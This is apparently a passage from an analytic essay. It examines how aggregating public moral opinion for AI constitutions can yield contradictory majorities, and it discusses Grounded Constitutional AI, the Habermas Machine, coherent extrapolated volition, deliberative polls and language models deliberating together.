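Collective Constitutional AI partly resembles the premise-based procedure, since people voted on general principles and the model applied them to particular conversations. But the participants voted on how a chatbot should behave, not on moral claims like p and q.

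**The case for following the premises.** A premise-based model can explain its verdict and apply the same reasons to new cases. Suppose the farming population considers a new kind of fish farm, and everyone agrees that it causes severe suffering. If people apply q to fish as well, 60% of them will think the fish farm is wrong, and a model that has adopted q will reach the same verdict. A model given only the public's verdict on factory farming has no principle to apply to the fish farm, and if it reasons by analogy with that verdict, it will agree with the other 40%.

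Reasons also let a model respond to evidence. If new research convinced everyone that factory farming causes severe suffering, support for r would rise from 30% to 60%, because everyone who accepts q would accept r. A conclusion-based model would keep rejecting r until the public voted again. If the research instead showed that the animals did not suffer severely, a premise-based model could drop p and withdraw its verdict.

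A written list of reasons is also easier to criticize. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that a constitution lets the public understand and debate a model's values, which is harder when the values come from many separate choices by annotators.

**The case for following the verdict.** The 70% who reject r can object that they never accepted the argument the model is using. Porello notes that only a minority of individuals infer the conclusion from the premises. In the farming population that minority is 30%, so most people would reject both the model's verdict and its reasoning. If the model presented that verdict as the public's view, it would mislead its users.

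The premise-based result can also depend on how someone divides the premises. Suppose only 45% of a population accept q, so the group rejects both q and r. A developer could replace q with two narrower claims: that causing animals severe suffering needs a strong justification, and that cheaper food is not a strong enough one. Perhaps 70% accept each claim but only 45% accept both. If a majority accepts p, the group now accepts every premise, and the model infers that factory farming is wrong, even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers face the same choice when they merge or separate statements for a constitution.

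People who care mainly about the verdict also have a reason to misreport their views on the premises. In the original farming population, the 30% who accept only q want the model to reject r. If more than a third of them voted against q, support for q would fall below half and the model could no longer infer r. They would have no reason to do this if the public voted only on r.

The conclusion-based procedure avoids these problems by leaving the reasons open, but the model then has difficulty explaining its answer when a user asks why. It could report that some people think the suffering is acceptable while others doubt that it is severe. This would be accurate, but it wouldn't give the model a reason of its own. If the model adopts one of these explanations, it overrules the majority on either p or q.

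A chatbot also receives far more kinds of request than people can vote on, so it needs some general principles, but a developer can check what those principles imply before adopting them. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour, because people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. In the farming population, this check would show that p and q lead to an unpopular verdict. It wouldn't settle which answer to change, because each person's views are already consistent and there is no mistake that the examples could correct.

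### Principles learned from people's reasons

*C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how far a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. It also reported an earlier finding by Kundu and colleagues that a few general principles about the good of humanity made models fairly harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over their behaviour. General principles leave more for the model to infer, so voters have less idea of the verdicts they are approving.

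In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) developed a way to derive principles from the reasons people give. Choices alone can be hard to interpret. In one of their examples, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and receives two polite requests for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one, which might suggest a principle in favour of detail. But in a written explanation, the annotator objected to the shorter reply's dismissive tone. Likewise, the verdict shared by the 70% of the farming population who reject r does not show whether they reject p or q.

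The method, called Grounded Constitutional AI, draws on annotators' explanations of their choices and on people's general statements about how AI should behave. A language model turns both into short principles, and software groups similar ones. The method then summarizes the groups and selects the highest-scoring principles. Bell and colleagues produced a constitution of ten principles, five from each source.

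This recovers people's reasons but not necessarily the connections between them. The method splits each person's general statement into separate principles before grouping them, so the final list could combine one person's p with another person's q. It scores the principles based on choices by how well each one predicts which responses people preferred, so verdicts influence which reasons it keeps. But because it scores each principle separately, it could still select two that together imply a verdict most people reject.

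Bell and colleagues asked 51 people to compare the whole constitution with one that an earlier method had inferred from choices without explanations. For personal use, 41 preferred the new constitution and 10 the other. On coherence, meaning that the principles don't contradict each other, 25 rated the new one higher, 9 rated it lower, and 16 rated the two equally. These ratings are readers' impressions, not a logical test of consistency.

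Another 50 people rated individual principles from the two constitutions. Their ratings of the two sets showed no statistically significant difference in personal preference or on six of the seven other criteria. Factual accuracy was the most common reason for choosing between the whole constitutions, but the principle about it ranked tenth out of 20 when people rated principles separately. So approval of separate principles can be a poor guide to approval of the whole list. Bell and colleagues treat their constitution only as a candidate and say developers should check it with the people concerned before using it.

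### Putting whole texts to people

Two other methods have people judge the whole text. DeepMind researchers introduced the Habermas Machine in 2024, and Fish and colleagues introduced generative social choice in 2023. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the steps they share. People first express their opinions in their own words. A language model then writes several possible collective statements and predicts how each person would rate them. Both methods use these predictions to choose among the statements.

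A text written as a whole is easier to keep consistent than a list that people approved line by line. One writer, human or machine, can make its parts fit together, and a reader who sees them side by side may notice when they don't. Many people would see the inconsistency if p, q and the rejection of r appeared in one short paragraph.

But comparing whole texts does not by itself rule out a contradiction. Suppose people rate a text by how many of its three answers about farming they agree with. The text that affirms p and q but denies r then wins with an average of 2.0, because the majority answers minimize the total Hamming distance from people's positions. The best consistent text, which affirms only p, averages 1.8. The contradictory text also looks like the best compromise, because every group agrees with two of its answers. If a text states one group's position, at least 60% of the population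 agrees with only one of its answers. A contradictory text loses only if the writer never proposes it or people mark it down for inconsistency. These methods rely on predicted ratings, so the predictions would also have to include that penalty.

A text can avoid the contradiction by being vague. All three groups might accept the statement "We should take animal suffering seriously when we decide how to produce food." This statement implies neither r nor its negation, so a model trained on it would still have to choose a verdict when a user asked for one.

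Contradictions can also arise between texts approved separately, just as they can between answers to separate questions. A population could approve p in a text about the effects of factory farming, q in one about the ethics of suffering and not-r in one about whether factory farming is wrong. A single text covering all three subjects would avoid this, but no text can cover everything a chatbot might discuss. Majority preferences between texts can also form a Condorcet cycle, as they can between chatbot responses.

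A developer could keep several constitutions, one for each major viewpoint, much like the set of reward models that Halpern and colleagues proposed. The chatbot would still need a way to decide which one to follow in a given conversation.

Revel and Pénigaud argue that collective statements of this kind should guide a group's discussion without binding its decisions. In their view, no single collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. The farming example supports this, since several procedures that seem reasonable produce different answers from the same opinions. Training a model on one winning text would give that text more authority than Revel and Pénigaud recommend.

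### When the weights depend on the context

An aggregation method may override even unanimous agreement if its weights change from one option to another. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) study systems that combine the verdicts of several ethical theories. Each theory scores every possible action, and its weight can represent the share of people who support it. The system chooses the action with the highest weighted average score. They argue that the weights should also reflect how reliable each theory's judgment is in the situation.

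In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can reach only one of two rooms. One contains scarce insulin, which could save many patients if a military blockade continues. The other contains an unconscious patient. The robot consults two theories. Under act utilitarianism, it judges an action by its expected consequences. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows established moral rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. The theories start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the insulin room scores higher under both.

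The robot has little computing power, so its predictions about consequences are unreliable. Both theories depend on such predictions to judge the insulin room, so the system cuts both weights to a tenth of their original values. After it rescales them to add up to 1, they are 0.6 and 0.4 again. For the patient's room, two-level utilitarianism relies on a simple rule about saving lives, so it keeps its full weight of 0.4, while the weight of act utilitarianism falls to 0.06. Rescaling turns these into about 0.87 and 0.13.

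| | Insulin room | Patient's room |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism: score (weight) | 1 (0.6) | 0 (0.13) |
| Two-level utilitarianism: score (weight) | 4 (0.4) | 3 (0.87) |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the patient, although both theories favour the insulin. This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires the combined ranking to prefer one action to another whenever every theory does. If the original weights were used for both rooms, the patient's room would score 1.2 and the insulin room would win. No single set of weights could reverse a unanimous preference, because every theory would add more to the preferred action's total.

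Szabo and Modgil prove that the violation can occur with weighted averages under two ways of adjusting the weights. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, women could have a higher admission rate than men in every department of a university but a lower rate overall, if they applied more often than men to departments with low admission rates. They conclude that the violation is not a problem, since a system that accounts for context may have good reason to depart from the usual principle.

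The robot example is less convincing than the general point about reliability. Distrusting both theories' judgments of the insulin room does not lower its score, because rescaling restores the original weights. The patient's room wins because its weights shift towards the theory that gives higher scores to both rooms. If we subtract 3 from both of that theory's scores, its score for the insulin room is still one point higher than its score for the patient's room. But the insulin room now averages 1 and the patient's room averages 0, so the robot goes to the insulin. The result therefore depends on where the zero is on each theory's scale, and the example gives no reason to prefer one zero to another.

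The unanimity in this result is among theories, not people, so the result differs from the contradictions in the farming population. The result also does not apply directly to Constitutional AI, where the grader compares two responses under one principle at a time. If every principle favours the same response and the grader applies them correctly, every comparison will favour that response. A system that scored each response separately and weighted its principles differently for each one could still favour the other response.

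## Coherent extrapolated volition: would reflection remove the contradictions?

Surveys, comparisons of chatbot responses and votes on principles all record what people think now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an extremely powerful AI should act instead on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If such reflection removed the contradictions from majority opinion, a developer could escape the paradox by following people's considered wishes rather than their present answers.

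### What the proposal asks for

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. The request for box A is Fred's *decision*. His *volition* is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him.

Most cases involve more than one missing fact. The AI would have to extrapolate, which means predicting what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. The AI would also have to predict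 how people would influence one another's views.

The AI then acts only where these predicted wishes "cohere". Yudkowsky uses the word for strong agreement among many people without strong opposition, so it has a different meaning from the coherence of one person's probabilities. He names three things that weaken the case for acting:

- Spread: the AI can't predict what the person would want.
- Muddle: the person's wishes conflict. For example, he would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
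- Distance: the predicted wish would be hard to explain to the person as he is today.

If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open, ask its programmers or shut down rather than guess.

Majority matching differs from coherent extrapolated volition because it rewards a language model for giving the answer people give today, even if they would change it with better information. If most people guess that the diamond is in box A, a model scores lower for correctly answering box B. The two methods can still look similar, since both start from the views of ordinary people and end with one set of answers. The model has also been trained on far more text than any person has read, so its answers may resemble those of a better-informed public.

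### The argument from contradiction

We can see the mistake about the boxes because someone can open them. Moral questions offer no such check, but the discursive dilemma supports an argument that doesn't need one:

1. Reflection would not endorse a contradictory set of answers.
2. Issue-by-issue majorities can be contradictory, even when every person is consistent.
3. So matching those majorities is not, in general, what reflection would endorse.

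In the farming population, majorities accept that factory farming causes severe suffering (p) and that causing such suffering for cheaper food is wrong (q), but reject that factory farming is wrong (r). If r follows from p and q, reflection would change at least one of these answers, though we don't know which.

The argument applies only when majority answers are inconsistent, and nobody has measured how often real majorities contradict each other. Majority opinion can also still serve as evidence. If any of the three groups is right, the farming majorities contain only one error, so they could be a reasonable starting point for working out what reflection would endorse.

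The first step is open to doubt for a large set of answers, such as everything a chatbot might ever assert, but it is much safer for a few closely linked ones. An author may believe every sentence in her book and also sensibly believe that the book contains a mistake. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, and some accept that all these beliefs are reasonable although they can't all be true. Like the lottery paradox, it depends on having many statements. With a hundred statements that can't all be true, each could still have a probability of 99%. But at most two of p, q and not-r can be true, so a person's probabilities for the three can add up to no more than 2, and at least one must be two thirds or lower. Anyone who believed all three would be firmly accepting something with at least a one in three chance of being false.

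A different objection is that some moral conflicts are real, and that reflection should not remove them. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) defend a similar view about the measures developers use to check AI systems for qualities such as fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a system can't satisfy three common measures of fairness at once unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same underlying rates. Dai and Xiao think developers should keep all the measures, because each one expresses a moral view that some people hold, and dropping it leaves those people unrepresented. They cite the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values can be incompatible without any of them being invalid.

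Berlin may be right, but a conflict between values is not a contradiction between judgments. A person can consistently care about both animals and cheap food for poor families, and regret whichever he has to give up. A developer can also partly satisfy conflicting measures. Dai and Xiao describe research on 18 datasets that found many models close to meeting fairness measures that no model can meet exactly. A model that has to answer yes or no about r has no such middle position. The case for keeping conflicts visible supports a chatbot that describes the disagreement, but gives little support to one that affirms p and q and then denies r.

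Conflicts between values do threaten the second step. After reflection, people might decide that causing suffering for cheaper food is wrong in itself, but that factory farming is acceptable overall because it feeds people who could not otherwise afford meat. They would then no longer accept that r follows from p and q, and the three majority answers would be consistent. The argument therefore also requires that people still accept the link between the statements after reflection. They will in the GDP example, because the link is true by definition. They are more likely to reject a moral link, so a developer who finds an apparent contradiction should first check whether people accept the link.

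### Agreement with the public is not a test of rightness

A majority can hold consistent opinions and still be wrong. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the country in 2000. Many would be horrified that federal law overrode the states on whether Black people were people, and he thinks most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Their opinions on these subjects might still have been consistent with one another. He expects later generations to find some of our ordinary practices just as shocking.

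*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general argument for caution, that the combined preferences of many people may not track what is valuable, what is good for people or what is morally acceptable. Replacing issue-by-issue majorities with a rule that guarantees consistency changes how opinions are combined, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging whether the result is right. If 60% of a population held the same cruel but consistent position, the global plurality rule and the distance-based rule would both adopt it.

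Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone affected by an AI system agree on standards for its role, such as that of a general assistant. They expect different systems to follow different standards, so nobody would need to combine all of humanity's preferences into one target. This helps because people who disagree about factory farming might still agree on how an assistant should discuss it. But people would still need a way to reach that agreement, and if they voted on the standards one at a time, the results could contradict each other just as the majority's moral opinions can.

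Yudkowsky doesn't treat his own proposal as a standard for what is right either. He writes that the combined volition of humanity would have "no moral authority", and that he would not have to change his mind if he disagreed with it. He gives more weight to one person's reflection. He is prepared to say that the right answer is the one he would give after learning and thinking more.

Representing the public can be a legitimate aim even when the public is wrong. Under Revel and Pénigaud's "mirror criterion", citizens should be able to recognise themselves in a description of public opinion, because they need this to govern themselves. Their "reflective criterion" requires people to weigh their wishes against conflicting values and reach considered judgments. Ordinary polls serve the first purpose. A model that reported what voters would think after reflection would be of little use to a government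 that wants to know what they think about factory farming this year. But it is a mistake to present a description of current opinion as the result of reflection.

### Why better reasoning by each person is not enough

A developer could not solve the problem by improving people's reasoning first and then taking the majority answer to each question, because the discursive dilemma already assumes that every person is consistent. Each group in the farming population could have reached its position after years of careful thought, and the majorities would still contradict each other.

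Individual reflection can even create the contradiction. In the table below, the 40% group rejects q but at first accepts r. Its members then notice the inconsistency and give up r.

| Share of population | p, q, r before reflection | p, q, r after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes |
| 40% | Yes, no, yes | Yes, no, no |
| 30% | No, yes, no | No, yes, no |
| Majority | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, no |

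Before reflection, 40% of the population contradict themselves, but the majority answers are consistent. Reflection resolves those contradictions but makes the majority answers inconsistent. If that 40% had instead kept r and accepted q, the majority answers would have stayed consistent.

Knowledge helps more than logic when it settles one of the statements for everyone. If research convinced everyone that p is true, or that it is false, the contradiction would disappear because people would then disagree about only one statement. Research could plausibly settle p, but it is hard to see what discovery would settle q. If both premises were moral claims, people could agree on all the facts and still produce contradictory majorities.

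Individual reflection is therefore not enough to remove the contradiction from every population. People's views might converge enough to make the majority opinions consistent. If they don't, the rule has to select among complete sets of answers, or the AI has to leave some divisive questions unanswered.

### Where Yudkowsky's coherence requirement fits

Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation will bring people's wishes closer together, and he wants the AI to leave options open where it does not. "Coherence is not a simple question of a majority vote," he writes. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one among 60%.

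He doesn't define how much agreement is enough. As an example, he suggests that an AI might act on a proposition if it were 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with it. If the AI applied this test to each proposition separately, it would be following a supermajority rule, and 80% support would not rule out a contradiction among five or more linked statements.

Weighting answers by how strongly people feel can resolve some contradictions. In the original farming population, if the 40% who reject q cared more than one and a half times as much about it as the 60% who accept it, the weighted answer to q would be no, and the AI would adopt the 40% group's consistent position.

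The same weighting can also create a contradiction. In the second farming population, 60% accept all three statements, 10% accept only p, and 30% accept none, so the majority answers are consistent. Suppose everyone cares equally about p and q, but the 40% who reject r care twice as much about it as the 60% who accept it. Opposition to r then outweighs support by 80 to 60, so the weighted answers accept p and q but reject r. Yudkowsky does not specify whether the AI should measure coherence on single questions or on whole positions. Measuring it on whole positions would avoid this problem, but few of them would have strong agreement.

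He does build in a bias towards caution. The AI needs more agreement to steer the world towards one particular outcome than to prevent one, and it should be "conservative about saying 'yes'". This makes contradictory instructions less likely, because the AI acts on fewer questions. But the AI still isn't neutral. If it leaves the question of factory farming open, the farms keep running, which is what people who see nothing wrong with them would prefer.

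Two days after writing about these rules, Yudkowsky added that he now regarded them as optional. He worried that it would be too hard for an AI that started out requiring compromise to replace its first rules with better ones. The first version was meant to determine from people's extrapolated volitions what should come next, such as another AI or a constitution. A single question can't produce contradictions between separate answers, but if people ranked the many possible successors differently, majority preferences could form a Condorcet cycle.

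He also accepted that a majority of extrapolated volitions might overrule a minority. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He thought programmers who ruled out such results in advance would be taking over the world. So the main safeguard he discussed was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and refuse to let the AI proceed. The 2004 proposal describes the wishes an AI should combine in much more detail than the rule for combining them, and its outcome depends heavily on how far people's wishes would converge.

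### Whether discussion brings people's views together

Philosophers have asked whether different people who each reached reflective equilibrium would end up agreeing. Qiu and colleagues mention simulations of this question by Lohse, and by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, but describe the beliefs in such work as highly simplistic. Having language models train themselves towards coherence can't settle the question either, since a consistent model may hold a position that the people who wrote its training texts would reject.

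Deliberative polls come closer, producing a modest version of what Yudkowsky wanted an AI to predict. The organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Participants talk in small groups with a neutral moderator and put questions to competing experts. When they answer the original questions again, they know more, have thought longer and have influenced one another. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the result describes a hypothetical public that has had a better chance to consider the issue.

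*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used nine of these polls to test whether discussion protects against Condorcet cycles. It looked at whether people's rankings were single-peaked, which means that the options can be placed along one line so that everyone has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, people might place coal, natural gas and wind power on a line from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. One person may prefer coal and another wind, but nobody who sees the choice this way ranks gas last. When everyone's rankings fit the same line, majority preferences can't form a cycle, and with an odd number of people, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option.

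Large groups rarely meet the condition perfectly, so List and colleagues measured how close each group came by finding the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single line. In the three-group cycle over chatbot responses, the line A, B, C fits the first two groups but not the third, which ranks the middle option last. The share is therefore two thirds, the lowest possible for three options when nobody ranks two of them equally.

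The polls covered thirteen issues. Nine concerned electricity policies and goals in Texas, and the others were the 1999 Australian referendum on becoming a republic, the future of the British monarchy, and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut, about an airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. List and colleagues expected discussion to make less difference on issues people had already discussed a lot, and sorted the issues by how much public attention each had received.

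| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average score before discussion | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |
| All | 13 | 0.506 | +0.101 |

The starting scores are not directly comparable because some issues had three options and others had four or five, and having more options allows lower scores. The pattern of changes remained after List and colleagues roughly adjusted for this. They also report an experiment within the New Haven poll, in which half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. The results suggest that most of the change came from the weekend's discussion rather than from other events between the interviews.

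Participants moved towards a common line, but they did not generally converge on an answer. List and colleagues measured agreement by how concentrated people's first choices were, and found that it rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. The issues where agreement fell tended to be those where the score rose more. People can therefore avoid cycles without converging on an answer, by agreeing on what the disagreement is about.

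The effect was larger among people who were better informed after the discussion. For ten of the issues, List and colleagues split participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly afterward. The score rose by 0.147 on average in the better-informed half and by 0.052 in the other. On the three issues that had received the most attention, it rose by 0.081 among the better informed and fell by 0.106 among the rest, which is why those issues showed almost no overall change. This fits the idea that learning helps people see the structure of a question. The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who end up well informed may differ from others in ways unrelated to the discussion.

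It is also uncertain how closely a weekend of discussion resembles ideal reflection. *Deliberative Distortions*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, describes the hope that discussion moves people towards the attitudes they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. It also describes the fear that group dynamics make people more alike, push them towards extremes, or let some participants dominate. Any of these group effects could make a population's majority answers more consistent for reasons that have little to do with better judgment.

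The study by List and colleagues concerns rankings of options, so it doesn't directly test whether discussion removes contradictions between linked judgments such as p, q and r. The similar condition for judgments is that people can be lined up by their answers, as in the second farming population. Discussion might make this possible, perhaps by making people who accept q more likely to accept p as well. A researcher could check by asking participants about sets of linked statements before and after a deliberative poll and comparing the majorities. In Kopecky and Betz's simulations, adding arguments made contradictions more common in diverse groups, which is a reason not to assume that discussion would remove them.

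### Language models that deliberate

A developer could try to save time by having language models do the deliberating. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in a simulated chat room. Each model first answered a question alone. The three then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and were told to try to reach consensus. The tasks were to count plastic disks in photographs of a jar, rate papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, judge whether an AI agent had behaved safely, and forecast football results at the 2026 World Cup.

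Across the four tasks, 1,241 of 1,244 groups reached a consensus, and the agreed answers were more accurate on average than the mean of the group's initial answers. For the disks, the average squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 16%. The models usually kept to the agreed answer when they answered privately afterwards. For 82 of the 100 conference papers, their private ratings matched the agreed rating exactly.

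This is weak evidence that reflection would make people's values converge. The researchers could score every task against a count, an editorial decision, a label or a match result that was established outside the discussion. The editorial decisions involved human judgment, but the models were still trying to predict a verdict someone had already reached. The farming population has no such external answer to check q against. The instruction to seek consensus probably also contributed to the near-universal agreement. Each group discussed one question at a time, so the study could not have revealed contradictions between answers to linked questions.

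Discussion also helped only when the models were different. When Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues formed groups from three copies of the same model, on the disks and the conference papers, the agreed answers were no more accurate than the average of the copies' separate answers. If copies of one model played every person in a simulation of humanity's reflection, they might therefore agree because of the model's own habits, and their agreement alone would not show whether real people would reach the same view.
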